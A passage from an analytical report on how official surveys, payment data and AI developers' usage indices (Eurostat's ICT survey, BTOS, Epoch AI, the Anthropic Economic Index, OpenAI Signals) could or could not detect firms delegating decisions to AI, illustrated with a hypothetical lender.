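The trend in this item depends on which firms are in the base. Among Austrian firms that use AI, the share reporting it fell from 24% in 2024 (Statistik Austria's press release *Nutzung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Unternehmen innerhalb eines Jahres fast verdoppelt*, 2024) to 21.5% in 2025. Among all firms, the share rose from about 4.9% to 6.4% over the same year, because the number of AI users grew so quickly. An analyst who watched only the first series would think that fewer firms were using this kind of AI.

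The other item covers machines that move by "autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings", such as warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. It is the only one of the eight that refers to AI making decisions by itself. A firm technically delegates a decision whenever its robot steers around a pallet, since nobody reviews the turn first, but little usually depends on it. Much more depends on how a self-driving lorry steers, yet a firm with either machine gives the same answer.

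Among Austrian firms that use AI, 13% of the large ones and 4% of the small ones have such machines. That is about 9% of all large Austrian firms and 1% of all small ones. The item measures the spread of autonomous machines reasonably well, but it excludes software that makes decisions about people without moving anything, including the third agency's.

### What firms use AI for

The survey also lists seven purposes. The EU results for 2025, as shares of firms that use AI, were:

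- marketing or sales: 35%
- business administration or management: 31%
- accounting or finance management: 23%
- production or service processes: 21%
- ICT security: 20%
- research, development or innovation: 19%
- logistics: 6%

Business administration is the purpose most relevant to delegation. The form's examples include drafting documents as well as more consequential uses, such as assessing risks, screening job candidates and analysing employees' performance. About 6% of all EU firms use AI for business administration, but because the survey groups these uses together, the results don't show how many firms use it to screen candidates.

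National statistics offices don't always use the same base for these figures. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that 7.8% of all Irish enterprises used AI for business administration in 2025. Statistik Austria gives Ireland's figure as 39% because its base is only the 20% of Irish enterprises that use AI.

### Sectors the survey leaves out

The survey covers manufacturing, energy, water and waste, construction, trade, transport, hospitality, information and communication, real estate, professional services, administrative services and computer repair. It leaves out finance, public administration, health and education. Countries could include parts of the financial sector from 2011 to 2013, but the survey has not covered it since 2014.

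Organisations in these sectors make many of the decisions that matter most to people. The 2025 results would exclude the hypothetical lender even if it had dismissed every loan officer. They would also exclude a benefits agency that let software stop payments, a hospital that let software set the order of a waiting list, or a university that let software reject applicants. The 20% figure describes AI use only in the sectors covered, so delegation could spread widely in the others without changing it.

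Finance is optional in the 2026 survey. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) makes sections C to K of NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities, compulsory. Finance used to be section K, but it is section L in the revised version of NACE that the regulation uses. A country that includes finance must add "credit scoring based on machine learning" to the examples for production or service processes. Even then, a bank that uses AI to score loan applications would give the same answer as a factory that uses it to predict when a machine will break down.

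The survey covers some firms that make important decisions about people, including staffing agencies (classed as administrative services), landlords (real estate) and phone companies (information and communication). With better questions, it could detect when these firms delegate decisions about hiring, choosing tenants or cutting off customers' phone service to AI.

### What changed in 2026

Countries had until October 5, 2026, to send Eurostat their data for the 2026 survey, and on the usual schedule the results are due in December or January. The survey covers the same eight technologies as in 2025, so the adoption series can continue without another break.

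The main change is to the question about how firms obtained their AI. In 2025 firms could answer that they had bought a ready-made commercial product, which included AI built into something else they had bought. In Austria, 56% of AI users gave this answer. Firms now report whether their own employees or an outside provider developed the AI, whether they used open-source or closed-source software, and whether anyone modified it. The new answers will show more about how well firms can inspect and alter their AI, but the form no longer includes the useful reminder to count AI built into other products.

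Firms that pay for cloud services must also say whether these include generative AI. CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), the Irish questionnaire, instructs them to ignore AI features embedded in other software when answering this question. A staffing agency whose recruitment package scores applicants should therefore leave that package out of its answer, although it could still report it under the eight technologies.

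National offices also made their own changes. Statistik Austria's *Papierfragebogen zur Erhebung über den Einsatz von Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologien (IKT) 2026* (2026), the Austrian paper form, gives no examples for six of the seven purposes, including business administration. The 2025 form mentioned screening job candidates under that purpose. Without that example, some respondents may not think of their recruitment software, so Austria's reported rate for business administration could fall even if AI use does not.

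### Austria's extra questions

In 2025 the Austrian Federal Chancellery paid for extra questions about AI, some of which came closer to measuring delegation than any question in the EU questionnaire. The extra questions appear in that year's paper form, Statistik Austria's *Papierfragebogen zur Erhebung über den Einsatz von Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologien (IKT) 2025* (2025).

Of the firms that used AI, 34% reported having guidelines on it. The share was 27% among small firms and 69% among large ones. Among firms with guidelines, 78% reported that these limited AI to particular tasks or areas of the business, and 71% reported that they included measures to ensure the quality of AI output, such as checking results and correcting misleading or discriminatory ones.

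Multiplying these figures suggests that about a quarter of Austrian firms that use AI have a written rule on checking quality. This is the closest the survey has come to measuring human review, but it doesn't show how much review takes place. A rule that someone must check results could require reading every rejection before it goes out, or only twenty of them at the end of the quarter. Employees may also ignore a rule, or review everything without one.

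The item on limiting AI to certain tasks is more promising because it resembles the list of reserved decisions that Pistillo and colleagues propose. But it doesn't record which tasks are off limits.

Another Austrian question is whether the firm plans to transfer "KI-Aufgaben" (AI tasks) in the next 12 months, and 35% of the firms asked said yes. The question measures plans to give people jobs such as developing and maintaining AI systems, though it can be mistaken for a measure of delegation to AI.

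The 2026 form has none of these extra questions, so Austria has only one measurement of how many firms restrict or check their AI.

### Why AI is hard to ask about

*Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage*, a set of slides from an International Telecommunication Union symposium, lists five difficulties. It is unclear what counts as AI when so many products include it or claim to. The field changes so fast that real innovations are hard to tell from hype. Respondents struggle to understand the questions. Survey designers have to choose between capturing new developments and keeping a consistent series. And AI affects so many areas of life that a survey can hardly capture all its implications.

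The first three difficulties would matter less in a survey of delegation, because its questions would not have to depend on the word "AI". A recruiter can say whether software rejects any applicants before a person has read their applications, without knowing how the software works. That question would also go out of date more slowly than a list of technologies, because its meaning would not change with the software. Some firms would answer yes because of simple programs that filter by postcode, so the survey would need a second question to identify which firms use AI.

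Space on the form is a harder constraint. Eurostat limits the burden on firms and asks some questions only every two or three years. A question about delegation would be of little use as an early warning if it were asked that rarely.

### What the survey could show about delegation

The EU questionnaire comes closer to passing the test on stakes than any of the other four tests for detecting delegation. For 2026 the European Commission offers countries an optional question on whether firms use AI to process data about individuals, such as employees, job applicants or customers. This would distinguish a landlord that uses AI to screen tenants from a factory that uses it to monitor machines, but a shop whose chatbot stores customers' addresses would also count. Neither Ireland nor Austria put the question on its 2026 form.

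A second optional question covers whether firms that process such data check the results for bias. A firm could answer yes if it only compared rejection rates for male and female job applicants once a year, so a yes does not show that anyone reviews individual decisions before they take effect. The survey has no question about how often people overturn those decisions.

The survey mentions decisions only in its examples, and firms cannot tick these separately. The closest evidence on whether a firm could take its decisions back from AI comes from the questions about who developed the software and whether the firm employs ICT specialists. These questions concern the firm's ability to run or change the software, not to do without it. A staffing agency with ten programmers and no recruiters would look well prepared, even though none of its staff could judge applicants themselves.

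## Why do other surveys report such different figures?

In late 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it, and 41% of the labour force used generative AI at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three surveys behind these figures.

The 18% comes from BTOS. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey of business executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of individuals that has covered generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The SBU also has a narrower figure for large language models, which is the closest match to the RPS figure.

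| Survey, late 2025 | Kind of AI | What the percentage counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Any | Firms that use it | 18% |
| SBU | Any | Employees of firms that use it | 78% |
| RPS | Generative AI | Workers who use it in their own job | 41% |
| SBU | Large language models | Employees of firms that use them | 54% |

Survey estimates already varied this widely in mid-2024. Crane, Green and Soto, whose work Allen builds on, compared 16 surveys and found rates of AI use at work from about 5% to 40%.

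### One economy, three adoption rates

In a hypothetical economy of three firms, a bank has 900 employees, 400 of whom use AI in their work. A builder with 80 employees and a bakery with 20 don't use it.

Suppose a bank employs 900 people, 400 of whom use AI, and two other firms employ 100 people between them and don't use AI. A survey that counts each firm once finds an adoption rate of 33%. A survey that weights firms by employment finds 90%, because it counts everyone at the bank, including the 500 people who never use AI. A survey of workers finds 40%.

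Now suppose the bank lets AI decide all its loans and dismisses 300 employees who used AI to help them make those decisions.

| Adoption rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Employees of firms that use AI | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 600 of 700 (86%) |
| Workers who use AI | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

The bank has delegated its lending, yet one rate has stayed the same and the other two have fallen. In a real economy, growth in AI use elsewhere would probably hide the fall.

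Weighting matters so much in the United States because employment is concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. The samples also differ, with firms of fewer than 50 employees supplying about 90% of BTOS responses and 38% of SBU responses.

### How much of the gap comes from firm size?

Allen concludes that the estimates probably vary mainly because the surveys use different samples and units of analysis. However, firm size seems to explain only a small part of the difference between BTOS and the SBU.

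Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% of firms using AI in BTOS accounted for 32% of employment, so weighting by employment narrows the 60-point gap to 46 points. Other weights based on size would not close it either. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest rate among the groups it combines, and even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI.

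The SBU's adoption rate is 78%, or 69.4% if each responding firm counts equally. Firms with at least 100 employees supplied 47% of the responses. Even if all of them used AI, the smaller firms would need a rate of about 42% for the average to reach 69.4%, and that is more than twice the overall rate in BTOS. So small firms in the SBU report far more AI use than small firms in BTOS, and the difference must come from the questions or the people who answer them.

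### What counts as AI, and over what period?

BTOS respondents get a yes-or-no question about AI, while SBU respondents see a list of seven categories: autonomous vehicles, robotics, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation, visual content creation, and "other". A list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, but it may also lead them to count technology that is not AI, such as a welding robot that repeats one fixed movement.

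The RPS covers only generative AI, defined as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. A loan officer who follows a scoring model's recommendations all day but never uses a chatbot should answer no. The survey could therefore miss the system that is taking over the lender's decisions.

Surveys also cover different periods. BTOS covers the past two weeks, whereas the main RPS question, whether people use generative AI for their job, specifies no period. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they did, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of once a month, which 45% of American workers met in the summer of 2026.

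Surveys also report daily use as a percentage of different groups. Allen cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 33% of workers who use generative AI did so daily in December 2025. The RPS figure of 12% is a share of all workers, including those who don't use generative AI. In the RPS, 41% of workers use it, and 33% of that 41% is about 13% of all workers, so the two surveys nearly agree.

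Even small changes in wording may affect the answers, as the research organisation Epoch AI warns. Its *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly survey that began in October, asks about the "past 7 days", where earlier polls asked about the "past week". Someone who answers on a Wednesday could take "past week" to mean since Monday.

### Who answers?

About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their firm used AI. If all of those firms used AI, the BTOS rate would be about 29%, still far below the SBU's.

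Executives should know more about their firm's systems, but they may not know what employees do with their own chatbot accounts. Early surveys found a good deal of AI use that managers had not approved or did not know about. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap, given how many executives now report using AI.

Executives may also give the answer that sounds best. Allen suggests that firms were reluctant to admit to using AI when the tools were new and security was the main worry, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure to show that they use it. Answers about delegation could be biased in either direction. A chief executive might tell investors that AI runs the lending business but tell a regulator that people check every loan.

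People who agree to answer a monthly survey may run firms that are unusually interested in new technology. About one firm in ten answers BTOS, while the SBU's figures come from 1,032 responses from executives. Readers can't separate this effect from the effect of the wording using the published figures alone. The Atlanta Fed could separate the two by asking a random half of its executives the BTOS question and giving the other half its own list.

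Although the levels differ, BTOS and the RPS rank industries in almost the same order.

| Sector, late 2025 | Firms that use AI (BTOS) | Workers who use generative AI (RPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

This agreement is good evidence about where AI use is most common, though heavy use need not mean delegation.

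### What the CFO Survey asks about jobs

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run the CFO Survey, a quarterly survey of chief financial officers and other senior finance executives. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a set of AI questions that 602 members of the survey's panel answered in November and December 2025. Another 132 executives from outside the panel answered by mid-January.

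In two open questions, the executives describe the roles and responsibilities that AI has replaced or that they expect it to replace, and the roles that it enhances. They estimate what share of their employees do routine or clerical, skilled technical, creative or managerial, and other work now, and what the shares will be in 12 and 36 months. They also rate how helpful AI is for 18 responsibilities, from budgeting to tax strategy.

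The open questions allow more specific answers than tick-boxes do. The lender's finance chief could write "approving loans under $10,000", which names the decision and gives some idea of the stakes. But the question about replacement covers both what has happened and what the executive expects, so the same answer could describe last year's practice or a plan for 2027. Splitting the question in two would give researchers a record and a forecast, and they could later check the forecasts against the records.

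Another question is whether AI has changed the firm's "decision-making speed or accuracy". A lender that cut its decision time from three days to three seconds would report a large increase, but so would one whose officers took as long as before and made fewer mistakes. A question about speed alone would give a better clue to whether the lender had delegated decisions to AI, since no officer can read a file in three seconds.

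The finance chiefs expect AI to change clerical work most. Firms that had invested in AI in 2025, or planned to in 2026, expected the clerical share of their workforce to fall by 3.2 percentage points more by 2028 than other firms did. They expected the skilled technical share to rise by 1.2 points more, while the difference for creative and managerial jobs was close to zero. This suggests the finance chiefs don't foresee AI displacing managers, though managers can keep their jobs even if AI takes over their decisions.

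Judging by the same survey, job losses would be a weak warning sign that firms are delegating decisions to AI. Firms that named a role AI had replaced or would replace estimated that AI reduced their total employment by an average of 0.14% in 2025, and they expected a reduction of 0.55% in 2026. A lender with 1,000 employees could hand an important decision over to AI and lose five people or fewer.

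The survey's main advantage for early warning is its panel of about 2,500 executives. Many were taking part before the Federal Reserve banks joined in 2020, so the organisers can ask the same firm the same question for years, which BTOS cannot do. Its drawbacks are its small size and low response rate. The 602 members who answered were 24% of the full panel, or 45% of those who had taken part at least once in 2024–25.

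### A survey of tasks that workers hand to AI

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey with more direct evidence on what happens to AI's output. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey between July 10 and 19, 2026, using a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Ipsos (2026) reports that it screened 1,747 adults to find 1,106 with jobs, then removed three of them for poor-quality data. It puts the margin of error for the whole sample at three percentage points.

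Epoch AI chose ten common tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, workers reported whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, whether it had taken over work they used to give to someone else, whether it saved time, and how much they edited its output.

One worker in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data (7.1% of all respondents), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). The 20% figure depends partly on how many tasks the survey listed, since a longer list would give each worker more chances to say yes.

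"Delegates" in Epoch AI's title means giving work to AI instead of to a person, whether or not the AI decides anything. A loan officer who used to ask a junior analyst for a credit memo, and now asks a model, counts toward the 20% even if she studies the memo and makes the decision herself. The figure is still relevant to whether the firm could return decisions from AI to people, because junior analysts learn to judge borrowers by writing memos.

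AI seldom does a whole task. Among workers who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for that work, but only 10% say AI does most or all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% say so.

This seems to conflict with the result for data analysis, where 7.1% of all respondents said AI had taken over all or nearly all of a task they used to give to others. That task was probably only part of the analysis. A manager who once paid a contractor to draw charts may now get every chart from AI and still do most of the analysis herself. The two questions therefore measure different things, and a panel would need to keep them separate.

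Workers reported that 37% of tasks took less time when AI did part of the work, compared with 53% when it did most or all of it. Epoch AI notes that the cause of this difference is uncertain, since people may hand over more of a task when they are in a hurry or when AI is good at it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

### How close is "used unchanged" to delegation?

Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or after minor edits. They made more extensive revisions to 27%, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

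These answers come closer to delegation than a report of having used AI. Someone who has "used AI" may have discarded its output, but if she used the output unchanged, its content had an effect. Asking whether she changed it is a rough version of the third test for delegation, which is how often people change the outcome.

The 66% is a poor estimate of unreviewed use, however, because it combines the 6% of outputs that workers used unchanged with the 60% that they used after minor edits. Workers must have at least opened the outputs they edited. Taken at face value, the survey therefore suggests that people look at most of what AI produces for these tasks.

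Even the 6% doesn't measure delegation, because it includes outputs that workers read carefully and agreed with. A follow-up question asking whether they read the output before using it would separate these cases from the rest, if people answered honestly.

The amount of editing is also a poor guide to whether someone changed the model's decision. An officer can reverse the outcome by changing "approve" to "decline", which is a minor edit. Rewriting a whole refusal letter to make it kinder is a major edit, but it leaves the model's decision in place.

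People described their editing once for each task, so the percentages don't reflect how many outputs each worker handled. A clerk who sends 500 AI-written replies a week counts as much as a colleague who sends two. People may also describe their usual habits and forget the times they were too busy to check anything.

The most serious limitation is that the survey can only measure output that a worker handles. When a lender's model sends its decisions straight to applicants, no employee can report that they went out unchanged. The share of outputs that workers use unchanged could therefore rise as review weakens and then fall once the firm removes people from the process.

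*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked RPS respondents' use of generative AI to their detailed occupations and tasks. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers use the technology in many occupations and tasks, but fewer than half of workers use it in most of them.

Such differences between people in very similar jobs suggest that AI use still depends a good deal on individual choice, because if a lender built AI into its approval process, nearly all its officers would use it. But the national pattern could also arise if some employers had built AI into their processes and others had not. Surveying several people in the same job at the same firm would show which explanation is right.

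### The proposed time-use questions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for their activities over 24 hours. The questions would run for two years from January 2027. The Bureau published the proposal on July 10 and invited comments until September 8. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that the Bureau still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

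The questions would show whether people have used AI and for which tasks, according to the notice reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). Researchers could then compare AI use with the time people spend on work, education, housework and leisure. According to the notice, no existing federal survey links AI use to a full day's activities.

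The survey could in principle track the minutes an officer spends on each file, which are one possible leading indicator of delegation. The diary normally records paid work as a single activity, though, so it would show that an officer worked from nine to five but not how long she spent on each file. The new questions would need to cover time per file.

Diaries also don't record decisions that take up nobody's time. If AI decides 3,000 loans overnight while the loan officers sleep, none of those decisions appear in the officers' diaries. The survey might detect that people spend less time reviewing AI's work, but it couldn't detect decisions that people were already no longer involved in.

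### Ramp's index of payments

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software, bases its AI index on customers' card and bill payments instead of a questionnaire. The index measures the share of its business customers that pay for AI products. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a respondent thinks AI is, and they are available quickly.

Ramp makes money from business spending and sells software to control it, so news that firms are spending more on AI helps advertise its products. This commercial interest is a reason to check how Ramp decides which suppliers count as AI companies, but not a reason to doubt its payment records. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms.

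The index also misses free chatbots, subscriptions that employees buy with their own money, and AI included in larger software packages. It can count a firm as an adopter even if nobody uses the accounts it pays for.

The amount a firm pays might be more informative than whether it pays. Many suppliers charge by how much work their models do, so the hypothetical lender's bill could jump when the model moved from drafting a few memos to deciding every loan. But the bill could also jump because officers asked for longer memos, and the invoice would not show which had happened.

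## What do AI developers' usage indices measure?

AI developers can count decisions that survey respondents never see. When the hypothetical lender's model decides loans overnight, the developer's servers still process every request and reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish usage indices based on records of such exchanges.

The records stop at the model's reply, however, so they don't show whether a loan officer read it before the applicant did.

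### How Anthropic makes its index

The Anthropic Economic Index first appeared in February 2025, and Anthropic last updated it on June 26, 2026. For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) worked in four steps:

1. It drew a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and one million records from its API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests to the model. Both samples came from the week of November 13 to 20, 2025.
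2. It had Claude label each record by answering set questions, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.
3. It matched the records to tasks in O\*NET, the occupational database that Epoch AI also used for its survey. The most common task, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of the chat sample.
4. It published only totals, and to protect privacy it analysed only tasks with at least 15 records.

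A threshold of 15 in a million is low enough to catch a new use of AI while it is still very rare. Anthropic also groups similar requests without using O\*NET's list and gives each group a description, such as "Generate personalized B2B cold sales emails" (0.47% of API records). If enough lenders used Claude to decide loan applications, a group of requests about approving or declining them could appear too. Its description would identify the decision, which none of the large surveys does.

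Each record in the chat sample is a whole conversation, but each record in the API sample is one request and its reply, because nothing in the data links a request to earlier ones. The API sample also covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it would not include a lender that reached Claude through another company's cloud service.

The headline figures for chat cover coursework and personal matters as well as work. In November 2025, 46% of chat conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. In the API sample, 74% of records were for work.

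### Five modes of interaction

Anthropic's model sorts conversations into five modes, which the company groups into automation and augmentation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Mode | What the user does | Example at the lender | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | Asks for a refusal letter and takes the first draft | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Asks for a spreadsheet formula and reports each error | Automation |
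| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude | Redrafts a credit memo over ten exchanges | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how to read a cash-flow statement | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Asks whether a memo has missed a risk | Augmentation |

The grouping depends on how much the user contributes to the conversation, so it is a poor measure of who makes decisions. For example, "Translate this document" is a directive request and counts as automation, but Claude has little to decide because the original text largely determines the translation.

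The grouping can also understate delegation. Suppose a loan officer writes down her decision on each file, asks Claude whether it is right, and always follows the answer. Her conversations would count as validation, and therefore as augmentation, even though Claude would effectively decide every loan.

### The rise of 2025 and its partial reversal

The first edition of the index is usually quoted as finding 43% automation and 57% augmentation, as in Empirical Economics of AI's research notes, *Anthropic Economic Index Report*. Anthropic's January 2026 edition gives 41% and 56% for January 2025. The remaining 3% of conversations fit none of the five modes, and excluding them gives 42% and 58%, close to the original figures.

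| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | about 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | about 47% | 52% |
| Directive (part of automation) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

When Anthropic published the August figures in September 2025, someone watching this series for early warning would have had good reason to raise an alarm. The share of directive conversations had risen 12 percentage points in seven months, and at that pace it would have reached half of all conversations by about March 2026. In the same report, Anthropic looked for the first time at how firms were building Claude into their software and classified 77% of business API traffic as automation.

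According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, Anthropic suggested that the share had risen because Claude had become better at giving accurate results on the first try and users had become more confident in it. The explanation was plausible, and both causes should have kept pushing the share up.

The share of directive conversations fell by seven percentage points in three months, and the share of automation lost half of what it had gained since January. Anthropic concluded that the trend was still toward automation but that the August spike had "overstated how quickly it was materializing". Automation stayed at about three quarters of API use.

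It is hard to say why the share fell. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at about 0.1 points for a million conversations. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and a memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But the company had also changed the model that labels the conversations, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It says such changes tend to have modest effects but gives no figure for this one. Relabelling the August sample with the newer model would have shown how much of the fall came from the change.

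The timing of the samples is another possible cause, because each covered a single week and many students are on holiday in August. It probably isn't the main cause, because the shift back toward augmentation was broad-based and came mainly from people refining work with Claude rather than asking for explanations.

The press reported each edition as a change of direction. In September 2025, eWeek reported that automation now exceeded augmentation. In January 2026, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. Both summaries were fair, but the data had shifted by only four or five points between them.

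An alarm in September 2025 would have overstated the rise in directive conversations, which was real but much slower than it looked. Even a lasting rise could mean only that more people were letting Claude draft emails and fix code without further discussion, not that they were delegating more decisions to it.

### More agents, less measured automation

The next edition (Anthropic, 2026) used data from February 5 to 12. Augmentation in chat rose slightly, to 53% according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation fell sharply in the API data.

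The fall in automation in the API is surprising, because coding work was moving from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can work for hours by itself. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and the index labels each call separately. After one instruction from a programmer, an agent might make 50 calls as it tests and corrects its code. A model that classifies each call separately could mistake the test results for a person's comments and label the call as collaboration. If that happened often, the spread of agents would make automation appear to fall.

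Other results from the same API sample are more useful for early warning. Two kinds of workflow at least doubled their share between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, in which the model monitored markets, informed traders and proposed specific investments. Proposing an investment is not the same as making it, but observers looking for where financial firms might delegate next could start by finding out what happens to those proposals.

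### How much does Claude decide?

Since January 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for AI autonomy, meaning how far the user delegates decision-making to Claude. The rating is meant to address the problem with translation, which scores high on automation but low on autonomy. The average for conversations from November 2025 was about 3.5.

Higher automation doesn't always come with greater autonomy. In November, API traffic was far more automated than chat, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November and February, chat became slightly less automated while users gave Claude more autonomy. Analysts who tracked only automation could have reached the opposite conclusion to those who tracked only autonomy.

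The June 2026 edition compares autonomy in Claude Code with autonomy in ordinary chat and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. Anthropic found that the autonomy rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference (0.25 points) arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they used the products to make different things.

The difference in working style is clearest for blog posts. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

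Claude Code's rating was still 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet, so its much more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models does not fully explain the gap. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That makes sense because an agent that can open files and run programs needs fewer instructions along the way, though people who choose Claude Code may also already be more willing to delegate. For early warning, this suggests that a firm's move from a chatbot to an agent deserves more attention than a move from one model to the next.

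The rating measures how much choice Claude has in doing a task, which can differ greatly from how much depends on those choices. Anthropic's highest-rated outputs include websites, games and presentations, which involve choosing among many possibilities. Someone who asks Claude to build a website for an office football league leaves it hundreds of decisions, none of which matters much.

Suppose a lender's software sends Claude a loan application and a page of lending rules, with a prompt to answer "approve" or "decline". The rules leave little room for choice, so the request could get a low rating for autonomy. But if the software acts on the answer immediately, the lender has delegated the decision. An index that used this rating to measure delegation could rank the football website above the loan decision.

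### The survey of Claude users

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. It sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Those with at least 15 years of experience estimated today's share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Many respondents, especially the more experienced, said that AI lacks judgment and knowledge of the context.

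People who used Claude in more automated ways expected better effects on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic can't rule this out, but it found almost the same result after accounting for how long people had used Claude.

The survey also has some bearing on whether people could take work back from AI. In it, 68% of respondents reported learning more with AI, and heavy delegators were as likely to say so as everyone else. This is only weak evidence that they could still do the work without AI. Anthropic notes that the answers are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning more. For example, a loan officer might learn a lot about writing instructions for Claude but forget how to read a balance sheet.

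The sample is far from representative of workers. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and 23% were managers, who make up 7%. Only 12% of respondents were women. The sample also excludes people who tried Claude and gave up on it, and people who use it only occasionally.

The usage measure is also imprecise for any one person. The standard error of someone's automation share can be as high as 11 percentage points with 20 sessions and 22 with five. These errors largely average out across thousands of people, but they would make it hard to tell whether a particular respondent had begun to delegate more.

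Linking survey answers to usage logs is more informative than either source alone, because researchers can check whether people describe their use of AI correctly and also ask what they do after closing the window. Anthropic asks people what AI could do and how they feel about it. With the same method, the company could ask whether anyone reviews Claude's output before it takes effect, and compare chat users' answers with agent users'.

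### OpenAI's index

OpenAI's index, Signals, uses a similar method but different labels. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the October 26, 2026 edition covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, whose accounts individuals generally manage themselves. It excludes the Enterprise plan and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, so OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business use.

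Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that OpenAI now samples a million messages a month from adult users. Automated classifiers label the messages, so no researcher reads them. According to the data dictionary for the first version, OpenAI then adds random noise to the counts, which makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message from the published shares.

The labels closest to automation and augmentation are "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (requesting an output or a task) and "expressing" (neither). In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 49% of messages were asking and 40% were doing, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among work messages, 56% were doing. Xataka's *Creíamos que la IA iba a escribir por nosotros*, a Spanish technology article, reports that doing made up nearly half of work use in the 2026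 data.

"Doing" is an even worse proxy for delegating decisions than Anthropic's "directive". OpenAI's classifier instructions define asking as seeking information or advice that helps the user, among other things, "make better decisions". A loan officer who types "Should I approve this application?" counts as asking, and one who types "Make this refusal letter more polite" counts as doing. But the first officer has delegated the decision if she always follows the advice, while the second has delegated only the wording.

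The October 2026 release also sorts work messages into 165 work activities from O\*NET, with data for nearly 100 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions lead US work use, at 21.6% of requests, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These figures are not direct evidence of delegation, because an O\*NET activity describes only the kind of work a message relates to. It does not show whether ChatGPT or the user made the decision, or whether the user followed the advice. Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail*, a French article on the same data, similarly says that the categories describe what users supposedly intend and not the results they get.

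The rise in requests for advice is still worth following up, because people who ask for advice more often may come to depend on it. To see whether they have, researchers could repeat the question with the same users a year later and also ask how often they went against the advice.

### How counting changes the trend

Search Engine Journal compared Signals with the 2025 study and found very different trends in the share of messages that seek information.

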